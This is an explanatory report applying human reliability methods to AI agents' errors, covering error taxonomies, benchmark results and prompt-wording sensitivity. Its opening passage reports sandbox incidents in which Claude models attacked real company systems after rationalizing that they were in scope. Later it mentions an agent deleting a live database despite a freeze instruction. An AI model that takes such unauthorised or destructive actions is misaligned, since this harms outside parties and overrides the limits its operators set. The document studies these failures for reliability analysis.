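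One reason for the change was a comparison using Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Other copies of the model looked at individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the run. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had judged only 1% that way in its reasoning during the incident. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly but did not do so during the task. Its error was more than simple ignorance but not clearly a knowing violation, and Norman and Reason's scheme has no category in between. People also rationalize, so this gap affects the classification of human errors too.

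It was also somewhat unclear which rule the models had broken, because none of the prompts stated which systems the exercise covered. In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic investigated this in a way that is impossible with people, by restarting runs from a recorded point, changing some of the evidence and observing whether the model acted differently. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often, as one would expect if the original error was a mistake about permission. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These experiments can partly substitute for knowing the agent's intention, because supplying the missing fact should make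 a mistake rarer but not a violation.

The same experiments also cast doubt on classifying an error from a single run. An internal research model ended its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, which looks like a corrected mistake. But when Anthropic restarted that run, the model continued the attack in most of the new versions. Anthropic concluded that the model may have stopped by luck the first time. Classifying an agent's error as a mistake or a violation may therefore require looking at its behavior over many runs rather than the log of one.

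### Schemes built from agents' logs

No published study appears to have coded language models' errors as slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. Most researchers have instead read records of failed runs and grouped the errors they found. They usually measure agreement between coders with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Scheme | Material | Categories | Kappa |
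|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Runs of multi-agent systems | 14 | 0.88 on 15 runs |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs in 11 settings | 9 | 0.89 on 30 runs |
| Luan and colleagues | 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems | 4, adapted from MAST | 0.62 on all 536 runs |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 public incidents | 12 | 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the category, on 139 incidents |

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, appeared in 2025 and has become a common starting point. It covers several agents working together, and its categories include repeating a step, losing the conversation history and ignoring another agent's input. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to four categories for agents that work on websites.

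Barke and colleagues come closest to separating slips from mistakes. Three annotators marked every failure in a run, then identified the first one from which the agent never recovered. Their scheme distinguishes between departing from a correct plan and forming a wrong one. When their figures for the different settings are combined, about 24% of the runs failed because the agent departed from the plan or instructions, and about 8% because it formed a wrong plan. The larger group includes both ignored instructions and unplanned extra actions, so it contains what in people would be slips, lapses and violations. That group also excludes the most common failure, misinterpreting a tool's output, at about 31%.

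Other schemes make similar distinctions. *BenchTrace* (2026) separates strategy failures (flawed planning or decisions) from operation failures (incorrect individual actions), and adds system failures caused by the environment. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed around 10,000 runs of seven models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They distinguish failures in actions and plans, in monitoring, and in evaluating the outcome, and link each type to a skill the agent lacks, such as keeping track of the state of a task.

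Researchers need to read more runs when their categories are finer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types within broader groups. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broader groups and about 81% of the detailed types, but even samples of 500 runs missed about one type on average. An analyst can therefore get a usable list of common failures from fairly few runs, but finding rare and possibly dangerous ones requires far more reading.

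Categories derived from one kind of system may also not fit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private information, and found several types of failure with no equivalent in MAST. Some MAST categories assume that the agents share a process and do not arise when each has its own context. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, drew on 27 papers to define six broad clusters of problems, from errors in calling tools to breakdowns in coordination. One of the six, measurement validity, covers faults in the tests rather than in the agents.

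Schemes also differ in what they count. *Aegis* (2025) examined 142 failed runs and recorded only the first unsuccessful part of each task, ignoring errors that the agent corrected without affecting the result. *TRAIL* (2025) reports 841 errors in 148 runs, or 5.7 per run, so the two papers' figures cannot be compared directly. A share of failures also cannot be used as an error probability. If 31% of failed runs involve a misread tool output, an analyst still needs to know how many outputs agents read correctly.

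### Agreement between coders and remedies that work

A scheme is useful for managing errors if different coders put the same failure in the same category, and if the category points to a remedy that works. Agreement in the table is mostly good, though the highest figures come from small samples. Barke and colleagues measured agreement on runs from the same settings that had shaped their categories. Luan and colleagues' lower figure, for the main category of each failure, comes from a much larger set. A fourth annotator then reviewed every run and chose a different set of categories from the first three annotators' combined labels in 21% of cases. The tasks and coders differ too much for a direct comparison, but a kappa near 0.9 on a few dozen runs is probably weak evidence that coders would agree as well on thousands.

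Coding failures by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators took 20 minutes or more per run, so researchers often want a language model to do it. So far, models have done this poorly without additional structure. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models given the same inputs and definitions can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. Bi and colleagues found that the best model they tried, GPT-5.1, attributed only 18% of failures correctly on its own. Their method, which first converts a run into a structured graph of reasoning and actions, attributed between 28% and 54% correctly.

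Even when everyone agrees on a label, it may not identify the cause of a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. For Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Someone who read only the failed runs might have tried to stop the agent from repeating steps, although some repetition seems to be a normal part of exploring a problem.

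Luan and colleagues tested remedies with software that replays a recorded failure up to a chosen step, gives the agents an instruction and lets them continue. In the main condition, a combination of fixed rules and a language model looked for a suspicious step and assigned it to one of the four categories, which determined the instruction. Agents that were repeating themselves, for example, were told to take an action that would make progress. One such intervention repaired 20% of the 536 failures, compared with about 4% for a single intervention at a random step without this guidance and 7% for up to three complete reruns.

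The comparison with reruns matters because agents sometimes succeed by chance on another attempt. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In one rerun of a failed task, about how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, the system gave the accepted answer while saying it lacked the necessary data. A benchmark would score that as a repair, although the original fault remained.

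This is the best evidence that classifying an agent's failures can help to fix them, but it is limited. Four-fifths of the failures remained, and all the runs used one model. The experiment also changed the location of the intervention and the instruction together, so a generic instruction at the suspicious step might have worked nearly as well.

Norman and Reason's categories have not been tested on agents in a comparable way. Some remedies would work regardless of the category. Removing the Replit agent's permission to change the live database would have prevented the deletion whether it was a lapse or a violation. The distinction matters more for remedies that rely on the model's response to text. Repeating the freeze instruction right before each command should help if the agent had lost track of it, but would do little if the agent tended to override it. A developer could run the task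 many times with and without the reminder, and the difference in the deletion rate would be more informative than the agent's own explanation.

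## How error rates depend on the task

Classifying an error helps an analyst choose a remedy, but the analyst also needs to know how often errors will occur. In human reliability analysis, the type of task usually affects the error rate more than anything else. HEART's nominal error probabilities vary by a factor of 27,500 across task types, while the strongest of its error-producing conditions multiplies the probability by only 17. If the same types of task were the most error-prone for agents, in the same order, an analyst could at least rank an agent's tasks using a table made for people.

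### HEART's generic tasks

The table below paraphrases eight of HEART's nine generic tasks from the full list that Aghaei and colleagues reproduce. The ninth covers tasks that fit no other description and has a nominal error probability of 0.03.

| Type of task | Nominal error probability |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar work, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Changing the state of a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
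| Complex task that needs a lot of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 0.02 |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar routine task, done several times an hour by a highly trained person with time to correct errors | 0.0004 |
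| Responding to a system when an automated supervisor interprets its state accurately | 0.00002 |

Each description combines several features, such as familiarity, speed, complexity and support. The two entries about changing the state of a system differ mainly in procedures and checking, which lower the probability of error by a factor of nearly 90.

Measurements of people give the values some support. Bell and Williams found 160 papers that could add to the evidence on task types. They considered the types well supported, but thought the spread of error probabilities around each value needed more scrutiny. The NRC has also collected published data on human error, including a table of situations in which a high percentage of people failed.

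NASA is more critical in its review of methods. It rates HEART's reproducibility as low because analysts may assign the same task to different types, and it considers nine types too few for space missions. The review also describes NARA (Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment), a refinement of HEART with fourteen types. In NARA, a simple response to an alarm that clearly indicates the situation has an error probability of 0.0004, but working out what is happening from a complex pattern of alarms has an error probability of 0.2. An analyst who knew only that the task was "responding to an alarm" could therefore misjudge the error probability by a factor of 500.

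Some features in these descriptions are hard to apply to agents. A clerk becomes familiar with a task by repeating it, whereas the nearest equivalent for a model is probably how often similar text appeared in its training data. Measurements are therefore needed to find out whether the same tasks are hard for agents.

### Human and model difficulty compared

Lexin Zhou and colleagues made an early comparison in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024). They tested several generations of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of information, and compared the errors with how difficult people expected each question to be. The models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, but they were not reliably right even on the easiest ones. Larger and more heavily trained models were less likely to avoid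 a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

A table like HEART's assumes that errors become more common as tasks get harder for people, and that the easiest tasks are very safe. The first assumption was roughly true of the models in the study, which are now long out of date, but the second was not.

Researchers can also compare people and models question by question. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when both are usually right. Suppose, for illustration, that a person and a model each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly:

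| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 84 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 questions, which sounds like a lot. But if their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 81 questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on about one (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82 anyway. Kappa, the statistic that researchers also use for agreement between coders, removes this chance agreement:

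kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 0.33 means that the errors overlap somewhat. The person and the model share four errors, where chance would give one, but most of the model's errors are on questions the person got right.

There is good evidence that people and language models make some of the same errors in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people twice on the same prompts. A wrong answer the first time was associated with a 3.84-fold increase in the likelihood of a wrong answer the second time, so guessing and general inattention can't fully explain the errors. The models' errors were consistent too, and some that looked idiosyncratic recurred across models. Both people and models failed a question about someone turning on a stove, in which the correct completion was that the soup gets "colder".

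People and models sometimes choose the same wrong answer, which kappa does not measure when answers are scored only as right or wrong. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) describes a puzzle in which X stood for a man and Y for a woman. Both people and models took "XYxx" to mean a transgender person, but the intended answer was a family with two boys.

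Models have also been catching up on tests written to favour people. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about space and time, social situations and linguistic tricks. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Its developers once wrote that this was better than every model they had tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed that out.

### Humanity's First Exam

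*Humanity's First Exam*, from Google (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), is the most direct recent test of whether models are reliable on easy tasks. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly four times, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

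The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and each solved every family of questions at least once. But when they had to be right every time, they passed only 86% of the families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%. Part of the 73% is to be expected, because 316 of the 544 questions include an image. But even if all the other errors had occurred on text-only questions, the error rate would still have been about twice as high on questions with images. More reasoning time also helped much less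 with images than with text.

At least three out of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%. On a single attempt, the best models had an error rate of 2% to 4%, compared with about 9% for the raters. The raters' rate happens to match HEART's value for a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention. The best models' rate is close to HEART's value for routine, rapid work, but at least fifty times its value for a completely familiar task done under ideal conditions.

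None of these figures would make a good nominal probability for everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if such a failure would look absurd. Selecting questions this way makes the exam good at finding weaknesses, but probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. The models also could not search the web or run code, whereas an agent with an image editor might enlarge the neon sign before reading it.

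*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the admission test for American law schools, which people find hard. On one official test, GPT-5 got two of 77 questions wrong on its first attempt, an error rate of 2.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a similar rate, 2.2%, on Humanity's First Exam, although people would find the law test much harder than the neon sign. The models are from different generations, and the way the easy questions were selected explains at least some of the similarity. Still, an analyst can't assume that an agent that does well on complex work will make far fewer errors on simple work.

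### Improbable answers and unbelievable ones

One cause of models' errors has no close human counterpart. Models tend to be less accurate when the correct answer is an unusual piece of text, even if the task has a fixed rule and the meaning of the text should not matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this from the way developers train language models, which is mostly by having them predict the next word of text from the internet. They expected accuracy to depend on how common the task, the correct answer and the input were. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

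| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common version | Accuracy, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating English into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The correct answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The correct answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding text in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but answered "30" when there were 29, a number that appears less often in ordinary text. Asked to decode a message by shifting each letter back 12 places, it produced a fluent sentence about the apocalypse that was almost unrelated to the message. It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common online.

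Bayes' rule gives a rough explanation. The probability of an answer given the prompt is proportional to the probability of the prompt given that answer, multiplied by how probable the answer was to begin with:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, the first term on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, and it would not matter how common each answer was. With imperfect decoding, the coded message might make the right sentence only 20 times as plausible as a wrong one. If both sentences are equally common, the model will produce the right one about 95% of the time (20 out of 21). If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common, the odds become 20 to 100, and the model will be right only about 17% of the time.

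Copying a supplier's ordinary name and copying a random-looking reference number would fall in the same HEART category if the clerk, the form and the checks were the same. For an agent, the number could be riskier to copy than the name, particularly if it closely resembles a common reference number.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) says the effect has held across a range of models and tasks, not just for GPT-4. In 2024, McCoy's group also tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the task or the answer was common.

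In newer models, the effect may account for a smaller share of errors. Humanity's First Exam includes 32 questions about manipulating symbols by rule and 52 about following constraints that go against a model's natural output. Both types resemble McCoy's tasks, yet only 27% of errors across all question types were outside visual perception. An agent can also avoid the problem by writing a short program to decode a message or count its letters, because the program works equally well on common and rare text.

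Both people and models reason less accurately when logic conflicts with what is believable. For example, people often accept the argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. The argument is invalid because other things need water too. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that models made similar errors and were more accurate when the content supported the logically correct answer. The soup question is another example, since "colder" contradicts what normally happens on a stove.

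The human reliability methods HEART and NARA multiply the estimated error rate when an operator must unlearn a technique and apply an opposite one, HEART by up to 6 and NARA by up to 24. An analyst could reasonably suspect that an instruction that contradicts normal practice, such as turning a valve the opposite way from usual, also increases an agent's error rate, but would have to test agents to find out by how much.

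### Whether models' errors cluster

Schneier and Sanders suggested that models' errors are scattered across subjects, unlike people's. Humanity's First Exam allows a rough check. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row for only about 70% of the families (0.978 to the power of 16). It did so for 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in relatively few families.

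On the law test, the strongest models' errors were even more concentrated on particular questions. These models gave the same answer in all five attempts on 92% to 97% of the official questions, and repeated their few errors every time. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, taking a majority vote of GPT-5's five answers corrected only 18. Small models were much less consistent, giving five identical answers on only 35% to 45% of the questions.

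The subject of a question is a weaker guide to error rates, which can vary widely within one subject. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered problems from a graduate economics exam, and the share of correct answers ranged from 98.7% on the easiest problem to 0.3% on the hardest. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 commonsense questions that contain traps, with five questions in each category. Eight models all failed three of the questions in every run and all answered ten others correctly in every run. The category about actions that defeat their own purpose included questions of both kinds.

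The subject of a task makes some difference to error rates. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording exam questions lowered six models' accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, but by almost 20 points in law and in ethics. The paper attributes much of the drop to the models having seen the questions in training, a factor that a table of human tasks would not include.

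Models' errors cluster, often around features such as spatial position in an image, an unusual answer or the particular way a question is designed to mislead. Schneier and Sanders were therefore wrong if they meant that the errors are random, but largely right that a manager can't predict them from familiar subject boundaries.

### Looking up a rate or measuring it

An analyst should not take an agent's nominal error probability from HEART. Its ranking of task types by difficulty may suggest which tasks to test first, but its error probabilities are far lower for familiar, simple work than for complex work, and that difference is much less certain for agents. Broad types such as "complex task" would also group questions that a model almost always gets right with others that it almost always gets wrong.

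The analyst can still classify tasks by type but will need narrower types, with error rates measured on agents. The families in Humanity's First Exam are a possible model. For an agent that processes invoices, one family might be invoices in a foreign currency and another scanned invoices with handwritten corrections. If the error rate on half of a family's invoices poorly predicts the rate on the other half, the family is probably too broad or the sample too small.

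Clustering also affects how many tests the analyst needs. Repeating the same invoice is less informative than trying a new one, because the agent tends to make the same error again. If each invoice has *m* runs, and the correlation between the outcomes of runs on the same invoice is *r*, the effective number of independent runs is:

effective runs = total runs / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With 100 invoices, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 180 independent runs. Running 1,000 different invoices once each would give a much more precise error rate with about the same amount of computing, but would require finding 1,000 invoices and checking the correct answers. Kelly and colleagues allow for the same problem by calculating the uncertainty of their scores with whole families, rather than individual answers, as the units.

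## The wording of instructions

An agent's error rate depends on the prompt as well as the task. Two managers who want the same invoices paid will word their instructions differently, as will two customers who want the same refund. If rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can alter the error rate, the analyst has to decide whether to treat wording as a performance shaping factor or as part of the margin of error.

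### Procedures and survey questions

The closest factor for people is the quality of written procedures, which human reliability methods weight heavily. SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by 5 if a procedure exists but is poor, by 20 if it is incomplete and by 50 if there is none. HEART multiplies it by up to 3 for procedures that convey information badly and by up to 5 for ambiguity about the required standard. These multipliers are for procedures that make a task harder to understand. Neither method has one for the choice between "close the valve" and "shut the valve", presumably because nobody expected that choice to affect the error rate.

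Changing one word in a survey question can change people's answers. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 54% of people with an opinion said the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75% said it should not "allow" them. Opinion questions have no correct answer, though, so wording may sway people more on them than on work instructions.

People who label or rate texts according to written guidelines are closer to operators, and rewording the guidelines without changing the task does affect them, but not by much. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. Another study found a drop of about 0.11.

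### Why a model may not absorb a rewording

An operator forms the same intention from "isolate pump B before opening the casing" as from "do not open the casing until pump B is isolated", then works from that intention and can forget the exact words. The operator also knows what the step is for and can ask a colleague if the sentence is odd.

A language model calculates its output from the exact tokens in its context window. Training on many ways of expressing the same idea brings the outputs for two paraphrases close together, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that they will match. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses this by treating the model as a mathematical function and applying a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point. In its simplest form:

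f(x′) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (x′ − x)

Two paraphrases of a prompt may have almost the same numerical representation in a language model and still produce different outputs. This can happen where the gradient is steep, so that a small change in the representation changes the output a lot, or where two possible next tokens are nearly tied.

Near-ties are probably more common when the question is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that models gave to texts under different prompts. For several models, the labels varied more between prompts on texts that human coders also disagreed about. Some sensitivity to wording therefore reflects ambiguity in the texts.

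### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University ran the broadest test of how rewording instructions affects agents. Their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. It compares the agent's short answer with a reference answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and the benchmark checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state. The researchers kept 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

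Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions, with the weighted draw between tokens switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- **Wording:** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Tool faults:** Software around the tools injected faults into 20% of calls. Time-outs, server errors and refusals because of too many requests were the most common.
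- **Tool formats:** The same data arrived in a different form. For example, the label "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

Twelve measures summarise the results. They cover consistency across runs, robustness to the three changes, whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and how often and how seriously it breaks rules. The measure for rewording is prompt robustness:

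prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases ÷ baseline accuracy, capped at 1

An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9 (72/80) for robustness to paraphrasing. The same formula measures robustness to faults and to formats.

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults and altered formats, but their scores for robustness to reworded prompts varied widely. The newest models generally did modestly better than older ones. Rewording cost most leading models little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request in τ-bench leads to only a few valid actions, however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search, and each later step builds on different pages.

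The paper reports that agents cope better with real technical failures than with superficial changes of wording, and calls this counterintuitive, but the comparison is uneven. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent would therefore see an error on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with 20 tool calls, about two runs in three would contain no visible fault, whereas every paraphrased run had a reworded instruction.

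Some of the paraphrases also did more than reword the question. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which lets the agent skip two steps of reasoning. Others add typos, which may hurt performance more than the rewording does.

For human reliability analysis, the ratio of accuracies has another drawback: it hides what happens to errors. If A is the baseline accuracy and R the prompt robustness, and the score is below the cap, rewording multiplies the error probability by:

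(1 − R × A) ÷ (1 − A)

The same robustness score can mean a negligible or a considerable increase in errors, depending on how accurate the agent was before the rewording. With R = 0.95, rewording raises the error rate from 50% to 52.5% for an agent that was right half the time. For an agent that was right 95% of the time, it almost doubles the error rate, from 5% to 9.75%.

### From very large swings to doubts about scoring

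Early measurements seemed to show that wording had an overwhelming influence. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, cite a 2023 finding by Sclar and colleagues that superficial formatting choices changed a model's score by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the work that followed. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Another 2024 study found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which had an accuracy of 9% on the worst prompt.

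Some of the measured sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. Many tests used a rigid rule to extract the answer from the model's text, so a model could lose the point for writing "the answer is the second option" instead of "B". *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that such rules exaggerate sensitivity to prompts. For one model, the spread of accuracy across prompts was 0.28 under rule-based scoring and 0.005 when another language model judged the answers. Three students checked the judge with 10,800 annotations and mostly agreed with it.

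Janeiro and colleagues found a related problem in tests that use the probability a model assigns to each option's text. The most probable option counts as the model's choice, which rewards familiar phrasing. The researchers trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it. On a set of easy science questions, the English model scored 5.3 points higher with this method, but when the models had to write their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

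Scoring artefacts should matter less for agents, because an agent's result is often a changed database or a completed payment. They may still affect the Princeton results. GAIA requires an answer that matches the reference after minor clean-up, and a casually worded question could lead an agent to give a casually formatted answer that doesn't match. This could explain part of the difference between the results on GAIA and those on τ-bench, which checks the database.

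### Why the 2026 results disagree

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It changed the questions in several ways and recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each type. The table gives the fall in percentage points for four models.

| Model | Rewording | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt |
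|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

Clean rewording barely reduced the performance of three of these models, while typos reduced it for all four. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and may have made the language more standard, and so easier for a model. Even so, the contrast suggests that part of the sensitivity to paraphrase that Rabanser and colleagues measured was sensitivity to typos and fragments.

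Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, also found that rewording prompts had little effect. They asked models what to deal with first in everyday scenes, such as one where a dog is standing safely in shallow water and an e-book reader has fallen in beside it. With 262 paraphrased prompts, the choices of four models did not shift by a statistically reliable amount.

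Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its average accuracy. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy mostly changed by 5 points or less. But for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. On a test of common misconceptions, one small model, Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters, had the same overall accuracy with the original wording as with a majority vote over paraphrases. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

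Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, found that the effects of wording also cancelled out in GPT-4o. They asked it each of a set of very hard science questions 100 times per wording. Replacing "Please" with "I order you to" changed accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but made little difference overall. Chance would rarely produce a gap above 20 points with that many runs, so the wording did matter for the questions with larger gaps.

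The effect of wording also depends on the type of task. Subasic and colleagues at the freelancing platform Upwork had five models rate texts under five versions of each instruction. When they repeated one version, the ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the versions, kappa fell to between 0.24 and 0.40, depending on the average used, which is a much larger drop than the drop of 0.09 to 0.11 for people. Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when the models judged whether an answer followed from given evidence, and only 0.28 for open-ended ratings from 1 to 10. A rating scale has many neighbouring values, so a small change in wording can change the score, while a database query is either right or wrong.

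Wording can also affect answers to creative and political questions. In *AlienBench* (2026), where models invent a creature from another planet, one model's mean novelty score was 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Some rewordings added hints, such as that the creature had "evolved". *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that some paraphrases of political statements reversed a model's answer.

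Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen 3 and found that larger models, and models that reasoned at length before answering, were more accurate and more consistent. Neither size nor reasoning fully removed the effect of wording. GPT-5's unusually large loss in the table may be partly due to its minimal reasoning setting, but Romanou and colleagues did not test it with more reasoning.

Some of the accuracy lost under rewording may also come from the test questions. All 13 models in Faghih and colleagues' study did worse on paraphrased school mathematics problems, by 3 to 6 points on average. GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. If rewording had no effect, some models would be expected to do better. The models may have seen the original questions in training, as with the reworded exam questions in the previous section. An agent should not lose accuracy for this reason when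 a colleague rephrases a manager's new instruction, because the original was not in its training data. A few paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the problems, since human checkers accepted only 92% to 98% of a sample.

### When wording has a direction

To use a performance shaping factor, an analyst must be able to say in advance whether a condition will raise or lower the error rate. This is mostly possible for changes that make a prompt less legible or less complete. Typos and spacing errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points in all eight models in Romanou and colleagues' study. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) describes earlier work in which unrelated text in school mathematics problems lowered accuracy considerably. Of the prompt features that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* examined, explicit rules for classifying texts helped most, although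 they raised agreement with people by only about 0.03. The same defects make a written procedure poor for a human operator, but none of these figures is an error multiplier that an analyst could compare with SPAR-H's 5 or 20.

The effects of harmless rewording are more like noise. Subasic and colleagues sorted the differences between their prompts into six kinds, including how the prompt described the model's role and how it specified the output. None of these differences consistently produced higher agreement across models, and the prompt version that best matched human ratings varied by dataset. Prompts closer in meaning did not produce matching results more often either. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the most damaging wordings were often unpredictable.

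Sentence structure may matter more than word choice. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring the clauses of a labelling prompt shifted the results by 8 to 28 points, while swapping in synonyms shifted them by about 3, which was not statistically significant. The test used a single base prompt and measured how much the labels changed, not whether they got better or worse. Developers can also search for a wording that works well, though finding one by trial does not give an analyst a rule for predicting the next. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, trained models to reformulate instructions and reports average gains of about 6% in writing titles, completing texts and summarising.

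### Separating wordings from runs

Changes in wording and repeated runs are separate sources of variation in a model's results. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, a wording that lowered performance on one question did so consistently across 100 repetitions, so repeating a single prompt would not have revealed the problem. But researchers cannot separate the two sources if they run each wording only once. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variation in a model's results to changes in the prompt, and note that this is an upper limit because they ran each version once. Variation between runs can be just as large. When Subasic and colleagues repeated an identical prompt with more randomness in the choice of tokens, agreement (kappa) was only 0.39, about the same as across their reworded prompts without the added randomness.

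An analyst can treat the prompt as one draw from the wordings that people might reasonably use, and test several of them. In an invented example, six employees each write a prompt telling an agent to pay supplier invoices, and the analyst runs each prompt 200 times on freshly drawn invoices.

| Prompt (invented data) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
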